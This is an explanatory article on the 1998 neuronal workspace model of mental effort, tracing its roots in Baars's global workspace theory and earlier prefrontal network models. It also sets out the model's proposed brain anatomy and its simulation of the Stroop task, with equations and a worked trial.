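# The 1998 neuronal workspace model of Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux

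## Mental effort and Baars's global workspace

The neuronal workspace model is a hypothesis about what the brain does when a person makes a conscious mental effort. Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed it in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998) and tested it on a small simulated network. Dehaene was a cognitive neuroscientist at the French medical research institute INSERM, and Kerszberg and Changeux worked on molecular neurobiology at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The model divides the brain's work between specialized processors and a global workspace. Each processor is a brain system that does one kind of work automatically, such as recognizing colors or words. The global workspace is a limited-capacity shared space through which the processors exchange information. The brain uses it for tasks that the processors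 cannot perform with their existing connections alone. The 1998 paper addressed why some tasks take effort, and the model later grew into Global Neuronal Workspace theory, a prominent and broader account of how information becomes conscious.

### Effort and the Stroop task

Working out 37 − 9 takes attention, but seeing the page it is written on does not. Yet a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while the visual system has to recover edges, surfaces and letters from a constantly shifting image on the retina. Dehaene and colleagues started from this contrast and wrote that effort is "clearly unrelated to objective measures of computational difficulty". This is too strong, since most people would find 3,712 − 948 harder than 37 − 9, and the paper itself cites brain-imaging studies in which frontal activity rose with the difficulty of an effortful task. The contrast does support the weaker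 claim on which their argument depends, that the amount of computation alone cannot explain why arithmetic feels effortful and vision does not.

In their own explanation, mental effort depends on whether the brain already has a route from input to response. Vision and movement use systems that evolution and long practice have adapted to those tasks. An unfamiliar subtraction has no such route, so the brain has to combine systems that normally work apart, such as those that read digits, recall number facts, hold a partial result and speak the answer. People can do this with almost anything they are conscious of, whether to judge it, memorize it, act on it or describe it. Yet the brain has no "cardinal area", a single place to which all the other areas project. A theory of effort therefore has to explain how separate systems can exchange information so freely without one.

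To study mental effort, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux needed a task with an automatic part and an effortful part. They chose the Stroop task, which the psychologist John Ridley Stroop introduced in 1935. A person sees a color word and names the color of its ink. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the correct answer is "green". Skilled readers can hardly help reading the word, so "red" competes with the right answer, and people slow down and make mistakes. If they are asked to read the word instead, the conflict almost disappears.

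The same printed word, with the same set of possible answers, can be used for both the easy task of reading it and the hard task of naming its ink color. Only the instruction changes, so the extra effort is hard to explain by the complexity of what the person sees. Dehaene and colleagues attribute the difference to practice. People read words far more often than they name colors, so the route from a written word to speech is stronger than the route from a color. Naming the ink requires the weaker route to prevail, and the workspace makes this happen in both their theory and their simulation.

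### Baars's theory of the global workspace

The idea of such a workspace came from psychology. The American psychologist Bernard Baars published a first chapter on it in 1983 and the full theory in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (Baars, 1988). In the book, he asked what difference it makes to a nervous system that some of its processes are conscious and others are not.

That is awkward to investigate by introspection. A person who tries to watch consciousness fade by falling asleep loses the ability to watch. Baars's way round this was to treat consciousness as an experimental variable and to line up pairs of mental events that resemble each other closely, except that one is conscious and the other is not. Baars named the method contrastive analysis. Applied to what people can do consciously and unconsciously, it gave a consistent set of differences:

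| Conscious processes | Unconscious processors |
|---|---|
| Slow, prone to error, easily disturbed | Fast and accurate at their own task |
| Can take up almost any content | Each handles a narrow range |
| Can relate any two contents; sensitive to context | Work largely in isolation |
| Hold one consistent interpretation at a time | May contradict one another |
| Run one after another | Can run in parallel |
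| Small capacity | Very large capacity taken together |

Speech illustrates the difference in speed. "Pah" and "bah" differ by about 20 milliseconds in when the vocal cords start vibrating relative to when the lips open. The fastest deliberate reaction to a simple signal takes about 100 milliseconds, so speakers control this distinction, reliably and thousands of times a day, on a timescale too short for conscious control. As for capacity, people who glance at scattered, unrelated objects can judge their number accurately only up to about four to six.

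Baars based his claim that consciousness can relate any two contents partly on a 1976 conditioning experiment by Michael Dawson and John Furedy. Participants heard a tone, partly masked by noise, before receiving a mild electric shock. People normally learn the connection within a few trials, and their skin conductivity then rises as soon as they hear the tone. Dawson and Furedy gave another group the same tones and shocks but told them that their task was to detect the tone and that the shock only marked the start of a new trial. This group never acquired the response, however many trials it went through. The experiment suggests that people have to understand how two arbitrary events are related before they learn to connect them. It does not show what happens when a stimulus goes unnoticed, because this group was conscious of both the tone and the shock.

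Baars also used an arithmetic example, ten years before the 1998 paper used 37 − 9. He thought that probably no one can calculate (9 × 325)/4 while doing every operation consciously, and that the rare people who are very good at mental arithmetic have most likely practiced until most of the steps became automatic. If so, the effort depends on what a particular person's processors can already do, rather than on the calculation itself.

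To explain the whole pattern, Baars proposed that the nervous system contains many unconscious specialists, all working at once, each with a well-tried procedure for its own kind of problem. When a problem has no ready procedure, several specialists may each hold part of the solution. They compete for access to the global workspace or form coalitions to gain it, but most fail because the workspace can hold only one consistent message at a time. The system then broadcasts the winning message to all the specialists. Any specialist that can use the message responds, even if it had no part in putting it there, and these responses may lead to new coalitions. As a first approximation, Baars identified the contents of the workspace with the contents of consciousness.

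Baars compared the global workspace to an auditorium full of experts who speak different technical languages and share one large blackboard. Nobody can tell beforehand which expert will have something to contribute, so messages have to go where everyone can read them. No central executive assigns the work. The specialists decide for themselves what to take on, although Baars allowed that some components act as executives, much as a government regulates a market economy without running it. Such a group is slow and a poor choice for any job that one expert could do alone, but it is useful when the problem is new.

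Baars took the architecture from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Raj Reddy, Allen Newell, Lee Erman and Victor Lesser worked on programs in which separate "knowledge sources" cooperated through a shared memory, and Barbara Hayes-Roth later developed the approach further. The researchers called this memory a blackboard, a bulletin board or a global workspace. Their best-known system, Hearsay, recognized speech. The sound wave alone is often not enough to identify a speech sound, so Hearsay combined an acoustic program with others that handled things like syntax and meaning. All of them posted hypotheses in the shared memory until one interpretation prevailed. Hearsay could recognize nearly 1,000 words from any male speaker in an ordinarily noisy room, which was good for its time. In *Global Workspace Theory*, Baars told Ramsøy (2005) that these researchers around Newell were the original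 workspace theorists, and that his own part was to "marry" their idea to the evidence about consciousness.

Hearsay's later history is relevant to mental effort. According to Baars, work on the system showed its builders how to improve the acoustic program until it could solve, on its own, problems that had previously needed help from syntax and meaning. They could then drop the shared memory, and they built a more specialized successor, Harpy. Baars saw a parallel with human skill. A beginner needs many processors to cooperate through the workspace, but with practice a single processor takes over and the activity becomes automatic. The Hearsay episode shows that a system can use a workspace to find a solution and then do without it, though it isn't evidence about brains. Dehaene and colleagues built the same process into their model as routinization, in which practice lets processors perform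 a task without the workspace.

### Dehaene and Changeux's earlier networks

While Baars was assembling psychological evidence, Dehaene and Changeux were simulating networks of neurons. They wanted to know what kind of circuit could pass tests that people and animals fail after damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. In their 1998 review, *Hierarchical neuronal modeling of cognitive functions*, they described three of these models as variations on one plan, in which a lower level links perception to action and a higher level regulates the lower one.

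The 1989 model dealt with delayed-response tasks, in which an animal sees a cue and must remember it through a delay after it disappears, before responding. Its basic unit was a cluster of up to several hundred neurons that excite one another so strongly that the cluster, once active, stays active. This continued firing serves as short-term memory without requiring any lasting change in the connections. It also resembles recordings from trained monkeys, in which some neurons keep firing throughout the delay.

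In 1991, Dehaene and Changeux modeled the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person matches cards to four reference cards by color, shape or number of figures. As Bock and Alexandre (2019), in *[Re] The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, explain in their replication of the model, the person has to find the rule by trial and error, and it may change without notice. Dehaene and Changeux gave the network's higher level a set of rule-coding clusters, one for each dimension of the cards. The clusters inhibit one another, so only one is active at a time. The active cluster varies at random and represents a guess at the rule. A positive reward stabilizes that cluster, so the network keeps following its rule, while a negative reward destabilizes it and restarts the search. Without the higher level, the network kept repeating its errors, as patients with frontal damage do.

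The same model had an "auto-evaluation loop" that let the network check an intended response against remembered outcomes before making it, so reward no longer had to come from outside. But the model could not invent a rule. Changeux and Dehaene conceded that its range of guesses was very small, "one among few possibilities", and that they had built in the rule-coding clusters from the beginning.

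Dehaene and Changeux (1993), in *Development of elementary numerical abilities*, extended the approach to the sense of number in infants and animals. Their network began with unordered detectors for particular quantities and could learn by conditioning to react to a given quantity. When they added a short-term memory, it could also learn which of two quantities was larger, a comparison that required keeping one quantity active while dealing with the other.

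The fourth model, from 1997, had to plan moves in the Tower of London test. In this test, devised by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, a person moves three colored beads between rods of unequal length until they match a target arrangement. The network generated tentative moves at three nested levels (plans, operations and gestures). It computed its distance from the goal without outside feedback, using the total activity of the units that stood for goals not yet reached. When that total fell, an internal reward confirmed the move. Otherwise the network returned to an earlier position held in memory.

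This model comes closest to the later account of effort. The lower levels moved a bead whenever it could go straight to its final place, and the plan units became active only when no direct move was available. Changeux and Dehaene reported that the network's error rates and solution times closely matched those of healthy people. When they damaged the plan units or the reward units, the network still solved simple problems but made aimless moves on complex ones, much like patients with prefrontal damage. The agreement is encouraging, but they designed the network around this one test and knew the human results, so it might be expected to do fairly well.

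### How the two lines meet in the 1998 paper

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux acknowledged these two debts very unequally. They introduced the model as an extension of their four earlier ones, and said they were simulating the Stroop task to make explicit the principle that makes all these tasks effortful. They never named Baars in the running text. His book appears as a numbered reference, dated 1989, which they cite for the specialized processors, for the absence of a cardinal area and, in the conclusions, for the expression "conscious workspace", which they said they were not trying to describe in full. The introduction uses the term "global workspace" without a citation.

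Later accounts of the model's origins differ in emphasis. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, named Baars and described his psychological theory, but traced their own approach to their earlier network models and called the workspace model the last development of them. Baars, in a 2011 preface to the book, described their work as "a brain interpretation of GW theory". The 1998 model gives both accounts some support. The idea of a general space through which any processor might reach any other is Baars's. The earlier networks had no such space, and each test had required a separate architecture. But Baars had offered only tentative proposals about the brain and no simulation of neurons learning a task. Self-sustaining activity, random variation and selection by reward all came from the earlier networks.

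The two lines of work did not fit together perfectly. In Baars's theory the specialists drive processing, whereas in Dehaene and Changeux's networks a higher level regulates a lower one. Dehaene and Changeux even suggested that prefrontal areas and a neighboring region might form a "central executive". The 1998 model keeps the regulation from above, with workspace neurons that amplify some processors and suppress others. To do this without an executive preset for the task, the network has to learn the right pattern of amplification. Dehaene and colleagues therefore dropped the ready-made rule clusters of the card-sorting model. Their new network starts with random connections to and from the workspace, and nothing in it represents the rule "name the ink, ignore the word" until trial, error and reward have produced a pattern of activity that performs the task.

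## Which neurons form the workspace, and how this departs from Baars

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux could choose any connections for their simulated workspace neurons, but to apply the model to the brain, they had to identify real neurons that connect in the same way. In 1988, Baars had placed the workspace in the core of the brainstem and part of the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and relays signals to the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In 1993, he and James Newman moved the workspace into the cortex but left the thalamus in control of what entered it. The 1998 model built the workspace from cortical neurons with long-range axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's signals to other neurons.

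### The brainstem and the thalamus

Baars set two requirements for a workspace in the brain. It had to be closely linked to functions such as wakefulness and focused attention. It also had to take input from many systems, let incompatible inputs compete, and send its output practically everywhere. The reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, easily met the first requirement, because people gain or lose consciousness as its activity changes. It also receives signals from all the sensory and motor tracts. Baars added the nonspecific nuclei of the thalamus to carry output to the rest of the brain, because their fibers spread upward to all parts of the cortex. He named the combination the Extended Reticular-Thalamic Activating System and captioned a drawing of it "A neural global workspace?"

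Baars illustrated how his workspace operates with the example of a person who hears speech on the left just as a glass falls on the right. The auditory and visual areas of the cortex analyze their own signals at the same time, then compete for access to the thalamus. If the person is ready to catch the glass, the processors that move the hand support the visual signal. That signal wins, travels down to the thalamus and then spreads to the rest of the cortex. The cortex therefore supplies the content, and the deeper structures broadcast it.

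Baars also relied on Benjamin Libet's finding that a signal reaches the sensory cortex very quickly but may take half a second to become conscious. He took the delay as a sign that activity has to circulate between the cortex and the deeper structures until it passes a threshold. But activity circulating among distant cortical areas could cause the same delay, so Libet's finding does not favor the thalamus in particular.

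Changeux and Dehaene later complained that Baars "only casually mentioned" connections between cortical areas. This is a little unfair, because he returned to them later in the chapter and named two possible routes for broadcasting: the long fibers between the frontal cortex and other areas, and the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres. But he treated both as additions to a system centered on the thalamus.

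Mashour, Roelfsema, Changeux and Dehaene (2020) raise a more serious objection in their review *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*. They argue that Baars's choice of structures does not separate the level of consciousness from its content. The level is whether someone is awake, drowsy or in a coma, and the content is what the person experiences, such as a red rose. A structure can be necessary for staying awake without carrying any information about roses. Baars had seen part of this problem. He compared the brainstem nuclei to a dimmer switch, which changes a searchlight's brightness without aiming it, and left the finer selection to the thalamus. The objection is therefore stronger against the reticular formation than against the thalamus.

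### A cortical network with a gate in the thalamus

By the 1970s most researchers had turned from the brainstem to the cortex to explain attention and consciousness, partly because anatomists had found that fibers from the thalamus, once thought diffuse, were fairly orderly. Newman and Baars (1993) followed this shift and placed their "neural global workspace" in the cortex.

Newman and Baars's proposal starts from two patterns of wiring in the cortex. Cells form vertical columns, which do specialized work, and a horizontal mesh of fibers runs across the columns. The mesh consists mainly of side branches from pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, together with long fibers between areas. When a pyramidal cell fires, its main axon carries the impulse to a distant target, while its side branches excite dozens of surrounding columns. Newman and Baars thought the mesh could combine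 the work of many columns into one pattern across the whole cortex.

The best evidence they cited for the long fibers came from Roger Sperry's split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. The patients' intelligence and personality seemed unchanged, but each hemisphere now appeared to have a separate conscious life. This suggests that a unified consciousness depends on fibers between distant parts of the cortex.

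Newman and Baars nevertheless doubted that the cortex could do the job alone. Columns in the visual cortex fire in step when they respond to the same object, but researchers had found this only in columns up to 7 millimeters apart. The areas that respond to the color, movement and sound of a humming top are much farther apart. The brain also has to break up old combinations and form new ones as a person's surroundings and intentions change. They wrote that for this "we must look outside the cortex itself".

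They focused on the reticular nucleus of the thalamus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons that surrounds the thalamus. The nucleus sends no fibers to the cortex, but nearly all the fibers between the thalamus and the cortex pass through it, so it can act as an array of small gates. In their model, three systems control these gates. The midbrain opens them when something new happens, the posterior cortex adjusts them based on present and past experience, and the prefrontal cortex closes them to whatever does not fit the current plan.

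James Skinner and Charles Yingling had tested the prefrontal part of this arrangement in cats. When they cooled different portions of the tract from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, signals from either vision or hearing began to reach the cortex, depending on the portion cooled. This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can block one sense at a time. But the experiment concerns how sensory signals enter the cortex, and a workspace must also let cortical processors exchange information with one another.

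Baars continued to shift his account toward the cortex. In *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory* (1997), he suggested that broadcasting probably uses fibers between cortical areas as well as fibers between the cortex and the thalamus. The 1998 paper cites only Baars's book, so its departure from him looks larger than it was by then.

### Cortical neurons with long-range axons

Dehaene and colleagues defined workspace neurons by their connections. These neurons exchange signals with corresponding neurons in other cortical areas through long-range excitatory axons. Neurons in a processor have local or medium-range connections, so the processor's information stays largely within it.

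Dehaene and colleagues used the layers of the cortex to work out where workspace neurons are most common. Most of the cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface inward, and the connections between distant areas come mostly from the pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3. Dehaene and colleagues therefore proposed that an area contributes more to the workspace if a larger fraction of its pyramidal cells lies in those two layers.

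For the fractions, they turned to the anatomist Constantin von Economo, who in 1929 had divided the human cortex into five types according to its cell structure. In his types 2 and 3, cortical layers 2 and 3 are especially rich in pyramidal cells. Type 2 includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and type 3 includes the inferior parietal cortex, farther back in the brain. Changeux and Dehaene later pointed out that von Economo had linked these two types to the "higher psychic functions", and that Santiago Ramón y Cajal had named the pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in 1892.

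Because cell layers alone do not show where axons go, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux cite Patricia Goldman-Rakic's 1988 review of connections in the monkey brain. She described a dense network linking the dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal areas to the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, to the temporal lobe, and to the parahippocampal cortex, which is important for memory. The areas that stood out for their layers also had wide connections, at least in monkeys.

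A neuron's layer is still only a rough guide to whether it belongs to the workspace. Most long-range fibers may come from layers 2 and 3 even if most cells in those layers have none. Dehaene and colleagues also gave no estimate of how many workspace neurons any area contains.

Later anatomical work supported the idea of a well-connected core. Dehaene's lecture slides *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (2026) cite a 2013 analysis in which Nikola Markov and colleagues combined many studies of fiber tracts in macaques. About two-thirds of all pairs of cortical areas were connected, compared with 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas. This makes it more plausible that the core areas could exchange information quickly, though a map of connections cannot show what the brain uses them for.

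The 1998 model kept the deeper structures but gave them supporting roles. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 connect vertically to neurons in layer 5, which exchange signals with the thalamus. These loops can help sustain workspace activity and give the workspace direct access to the processors. The reticular formation, which was part of Baars's workspace, lies outside the 1998 workspace and sends vigilance signals that raise or lower the workspace's activity, a role close to that of the dimmer switch in Baars's own comparison.

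The workspace has no single location because its neurons are defined by their connections. Dehaene and colleagues wrote that workspace neurons occur in many areas "in variable proportions". The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex has a high proportion but is not itself the workspace, and a region can contain both workspace neurons and processors. For example, Dehaene and colleagues placed the anterior cingulate cortex in the brain's evaluation circuits and also expected it to be one of the two regions that contribute most to the workspace.

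It is easy to overlook that the workspace extends beyond the prefrontal cortex. Baars told Ramsøy, in *Understanding MindBrain*, that on Dehaene's view neurons in the prefrontal cortex behave like a global workspace, and he judged the model "perhaps too simple". In 2020, Mashour and colleagues clarified that the prefrontal cortex is not the "exclusive territory" of conscious access and that other hubs, such as the anterior temporal cortex and the precuneus, may be equally important. A workspace spread over so many areas can explain why no one has found a single center of consciousness. It is also harder to test, because a person who loses one area still has workspace neurons in the others.

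### How the workspace behaves

Dehaene and colleagues connected the workspace to five kinds of processor, in a scheme that they adapted from the neurologist Marsel Mesulam:

| Processors | What they give the workspace | Some of the brain areas involved |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Access to objects and speech in the present | Temporal lobes; inferior parietal cortex |
| Action | A way to guide plans, movements and speech | Premotor cortex; basal ganglia; cerebellum; Broca's area |
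| Long-term memory | Access to past events | Hippocampus and neighboring cortex; stores across the cortex |
| Evaluation | A positive or negative value for the current content | Orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex; amygdala |
| Attention | A way to shift focus without any outward movement | Parietal areas, especially for attention to places |

In the model, people can report what is in the workspace because its links to action reach the high-level circuits for speech and gesture. The links to evaluation run in both directions, which gives the workspace an auto-evaluation loop like the one in the card-sorting network.

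Many processors send signals toward the workspace, but only some of these signals enter it. Descending connections from workspace neurons select among them by amplifying the output of some processors and suppressing that of others. In the Stroop task, they have to strengthen the response to the ink color and weaken the response to the word. The long descending axons are all excitatory, so they suppress a processor indirectly, by exciting local inhibitory neurons that reduce its response.

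In the workspace, a group of neurons becomes active suddenly and together, while the rest are inhibited. Workspace neurons connect so widely that only one such pattern can exist at a time. Connections within processors are more local, so several patterns can coexist there. This difference in wiring could underlie Baars's contrast between a serial conscious system and many parallel unconscious ones.

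Once active, a pattern can sustain itself and resist changes in the processors. This lets a person hold on to an instruction while the stimuli change, but the person also needs to be able to abandon a bad idea. As in the card-sorting network, another pattern can take over at random after a negative evaluation. In this model, that can also happen when attention fails. Dehaene and colleagues called this random replacement a "generator of diversity".

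The vigilance signal affects the workspace as a whole. Large changes in the signal turn the workspace on in waking and off in slow-wave (deep) sleep, while smaller changes adjust its activity during the day. Vigilance rises when something is new, unexpected or emotionally important and falls during routine activity.

### The neural and the cognitive version

The two versions share the idea of a limited space that connects specialized processors, but they differ on most of the details:

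| | Baars, 1988 | Dehaene and colleagues, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory explains | The difference between conscious and unconscious processes | Why some tasks take mental effort |
| What the workspace is | An exchange for information | A population of neurons, with one pattern of firing at a time |
| What it does | Broadcasts a message to all processors | Amplifies some processors and suppresses others |
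| What selects the content | Competition and cooperation among processors | Descending connections, random variation and reward |
| Where it is in the brain | Tentatively, the reticular formation and thalamus | Long-axon cortical neurons, especially in prefrontal and parietal cortex |

The first row has the largest consequences. A person who names the color of a plain green patch is conscious of the green, so in Baars's theory the color must be in the workspace. But Dehaene and colleagues predicted no workspace activity during routine tasks, and naming a color is a routine task. If workspace activity were consciousness, their model would imply that people name colors without being conscious of them. The prediction makes sense only if workspace activity reflects effort, which is all they claimed to explain.

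Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux left room for a wider theory by writing that any object a person attends to can enter the workspace. Dehaene's 2026 lecture also points to William James, who held that consciousness "is only intense when nerve-processes are hesitant". On that view, effort and consciousness increase together. The later theory dropped the requirement of effort. In *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (2011), Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache write that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain selects, amplifies and broadcasts it to many distant areas.

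The 1998 paper does not use the words "broadcast" or "ignition". Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache trace "ignition" to a 2003 paper, but the 1998 paper already describes workspace activity as "sudden, coherent and exclusive". Changeux and Dehaene later repeated this description and applied the term "ignition" to it.

The concept of broadcast changed more. In Baars's theory, a processor receives a message and responds if it can use it. In the 1998 model, a descending signal changes how strongly a processor responds to its own input. The model still implies that information becomes widely available, because workspace neurons have links to every kind of processor and can make their content reportable. But Dehaene and colleagues worked out the control of processors in much more detail than the delivery of information to them. In this respect their model resembles Tim Shallice's older idea of a supervisory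 system that controls specialized subsystems through inhibition, which Dehaene now lists among the model's precursors. Newman and Baars had also moved away from treating broadcast as a simple message. For them, broadcasting activates the cortex and directs attention but "does not add any informational content" to what the cortex already represents.

The versions also differ in how something gets into the workspace. Baars let the receiving processors influence the competition, and he compared their feedback to television ratings, which keep popular programs on the air and remove the others. In the 1998 model, the active workspace pattern determines which processors get in, while chance and reward determine the pattern. This suits a person searching for an unknown rule better than it suits a sudden loud noise, which takes over attention without any search. The noise would raise vigilance, but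 vigilance increases the activity of all workspace neurons, so it cannot pick out the noise. Dehaene and colleagues listed a mechanism for detecting novelty among the things the model still needed. By 2011, the theory gave the stimulus a larger role. Its signal climbs through the processors for roughly the first 300 milliseconds, and only then does the workspace amplify it if it fits the person's goals and attention.

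Baars remained less committed to particular brain areas. In *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) replied to researchers who had argued that the prefrontal cortex plays no causal part in consciousness. Baars and his coauthors thought the evidence favored a prefrontal role, but denied that global workspace theory makes the prefrontal cortex essential for conscious vision. They added that the 1988 version of the theory "made no assertions about the role of cortex in consciousness".

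This last statement goes too far. In the 1988 book, cortical processors supply conscious content, and the book cited evidence that cortical activity does not become conscious without support from deeper structures. But Baars, Geld and Kozma are right that the book did not identify any cortical area as the workspace. If long-range cortical neurons turned out to have no special role in effortful tasks, Baars could look for the workspace elsewhere in the brain, but the central claim of the 1998 model would be false.

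## Building and running the Stroop simulation

Dehaene and colleagues simulated a small network and gave it the Stroop task because anatomy alone could not show that neurons with long axons would enable a network to perform an effortful task. Each unit in the network is coarse, representing the activity of about 100 neurons with a single number between 0 and 1. Changeux and Dehaene later wrote that they had found no way to model such tasks with detailed, spiking neurons. Coarse units also let them simulate enough trials for the network to learn from reward.

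### The network

Four input units represent written words (say "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow"), and four others represent ink colors. They activate matching units in a word processor and a color processor. Four naming units represent the possible answers. Each word unit and each color unit connects directly to the naming unit for the same color. The naming units inhibit one another, so the most active one soon suppresses the rest.

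Dehaene and colleagues made the word-to-name connections stronger than the color-to-name connections, to reflect people's greater practice at reading. As a result, when the word and ink color conflict, the processors on their own name the word.

The connections to and from the workspace were random but patchy. Each processor was most likely to contact workspace units in one region, with a probability that fell off along a bell curve, and it received connections from the same region with a similar probability. Any two units were seldom connected in both directions, but a region that received signals from several processor units was very likely to send signals back to them.

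The network receives no instruction, so only the reward after each response distinguishes reading the word from naming the ink color. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

### The rules for activity and learning

The activity of an excitatory unit is

S = sigmoid(A × F(D)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A is the unit's ascending input, the sum of the signals that reach it through ordinary connections, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. D is the descending input from higher units, such as workspace units. The function F turns D into a multiplier that approaches 0 when D is strongly negative, equals 1 when D is 0 and approaches 2 when D is strongly positive. The workspace can thus cancel a unit's ascending input or nearly double it, but it does not itself supply the unit with color or word information.

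After each response, the connection between two excitatory units changes by

Δw = ε R S_pre (2 S_post − 1).

Here ε is the learning rate, R is the reward, and S_pre and S_post are the activities of the sending and receiving units. The bracket is positive if the receiving unit's activity is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. After a correct answer, an active unit therefore strengthens its connections to other active units and weakens its connections to inactive ones. After an error, these changes reverse. Connection strengths stay between 0 and 7.

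This rule does not apply to connections from excitatory to inhibitory units, which the workspace needs to suppress a processor. The network therefore cannot learn these connections and has to find workspace units that already have them.

The search also depends on a vigilance signal V, which acts on all workspace units as a descending input. V falls by 0.1 V after a correct response and rises by 0.5 (1 − V) after an error. If V is 0.2, one error raises it by half of 0.8, to 0.6. It then takes about ten correct responses to bring V back to 0.2.

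The other rule weakens the pattern that led to the error. Each excitatory connection in the workspace has a short-term multiplier. After an error, the multiplier halves if the units at both ends have activity above 0.5. In every other case it recovers a fifth of the distance to 1, so a multiplier that has dropped from 1 to 0.5 rises to 0.6 on the next correct trial and then to 0.68. For a few trials the old pattern is harder to sustain, so other patterns are more likely to replace it. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that the molecular basis could be receptors that change shape when a reward signal arrives just after the neuron has been active.

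### A trial worked by hand

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the workspace can reverse the outcome of a trial. Dehaene and colleagues gave only the limits of F and its value at 0, so this example assumes F(x) = 2 sigmoid(x), a simple function that fits. Suppose the word "red" appears in green ink. The color unit receives an ascending input of 2, and the word unit receives 3 to represent the word's stronger connections.

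| | Color unit ("green") | Word unit ("red") |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending input | 2 | 3 |
| Activity without a descending signal | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Descending signal | +2 | −2 |
| Multiplier F | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Input after multiplication | 3.52 | 0.72 |
| Activity with the descending signal | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Without the workspace the word wins, 0.95 to 0.88, and the network wrongly answers "red". With it, the color wins by 0.97 to 0.67.

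Most of the reversal comes from suppression. If the workspace only amplified the color, the color's activity would barely exceed the word's, at 0.97 to 0.95. If it only suppressed the word, the gap would be wider, at 0.88 to 0.67. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at high activity, so amplification adds little to the activity of a unit that is already responding strongly.

### The 200-trial run

The network could do two routine tasks without the workspace. In the first, it used the direct connections to name a color with no word present. If vigilance started high, some workspace units became active, but vigilance soon fell and the answers stayed correct. In the second, it read a word printed in a conflicting color, and the stronger word route determined the answer.

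Dehaene and colleagues plotted a run of 200 trials in which they switched to the Stroop task, without warning, after trial 20. The network kept reading the words and made a series of errors. Vigilance rose, and workspace units suddenly became active in patterns that varied from trial to trial. Patterns that led to a wrong answer tended not to return. After a search of about 30 trials, the network settled on a pattern that worked.

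This pattern amplified the color units and suppressed the word units. Strong connections among its units kept it active between trials. Changeux and Dehaene wrote in their 2008 review that the successful pattern amplifies the word units, but this must be a slip. In both their figure caption and the 1998 paper, the pattern amplifies the color units, and amplifying the word units would produce the wrong answer.

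When Dehaene and colleagues repeated the simulation with different initial connections, the network always reached a pattern of this kind after about 5 to 50 trials, though the units in the pattern varied. They attributed this success to the patchy wiring, which ensures that some part of the workspace already has suitable connections.

Once the search was over, the network still needed the workspace for every correct answer. Workspace activity stayed high even on the occasional trials in which word and ink agreed. But vigilance gradually fell with a series of correct answers, and whenever workspace activity lapsed, the network made an error, which immediately reactivated the workspace. The model therefore produces something like lapses of attention without a rule written for them.

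Meanwhile, the processors were learning. If the activities are those from the worked trial, with the "green" naming unit at 0.9 and the "red" one at 0.1, then after the correct answer the color-to-name connection for green grows by 0.78ε and the word-to-name connection for red shrinks by 0.54ε. Over many trials, the color route becomes stronger than the word route. In this process, called routinization, the network went through longer and longer stretches of correct answers without workspace activity, until the processors handled the task alone.

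The network can also pass delayed-response versions of the tasks. Processor and workspace units excite each other, and this loop can keep a color unit active after its input has stopped. With a delay, even plain color naming requires the workspace, so in the model a task may need the workspace because of either a delay or a conflict.

### Comparison with earlier Stroop models

Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published the best-known earlier simulation in 1990. It also has a color route and a stronger word route, but it includes one unit for naming colors and another for reading words. The modelers switch on the unit for the task they want, and that unit makes its own route more responsive. Dehaene and colleagues' main advance was to do without such units.

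Still, their network needs some structure in place before it can learn the rule. The color units and word units already form separate groups, and the workspace must contain connections that can favor one group over the other. Reward then selects among these connections. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged part of this limit. They taught their network only one effortful task, and they listed as an open problem how varied the initial connections must be for a network to learn several tasks.

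People can both follow an instruction and discover a task for themselves, but each model can do only one of these. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's network follows instructions, while the 1998 network discovers the task through a long series of errors. People in an ordinary Stroop experiment hear the rule before they start, so they don't need to search for it. The 1998 network's search phase is closer to the card-sorting test, in which people have to find the rule themselves.

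In *Apophatic science*, Bridewell and Isaac (2021) overstate the case when they write that the network's period of error and effort closely mirrors the human pattern, because Dehaene and colleagues did not compare it with a human learning curve. Their conclusion that a network can learn the Stroop task from reward without explicit rules is better supported.

Dehaene and colleagues also fitted no reaction times, reporting only errors and activity. The Stroop effect mainly concerns how much a conflicting word slows people down, and the 1990 model reproduced the main differences in human response times. This difference may be one reason the older model remained the usual starting point. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model*, an online textbook chapter, introduces the task through the 1990 model and notes how widely researchers have applied that model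 to other phenomena.

### What a replication would need

The 1998 paper gives its equations in full but leaves out much of what a programmer would need to run them. It does not give the number of workspace units, either in the text or in the labels on the plot of the 200-trial run. It also omits the learning rate, the initial connection strengths and the width of the patches. The search is "partly random", but the printed equations contain no random term.

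The activity equation seems incomplete. It has no bias term, a constant that sets a unit's resting level, so a unit has an activity of sigmoid(0), or 0.5, when it receives no input or is completely suppressed (F = 0). The program presumably had some way to silence units, but anyone replicating the simulation would have to guess what it was.

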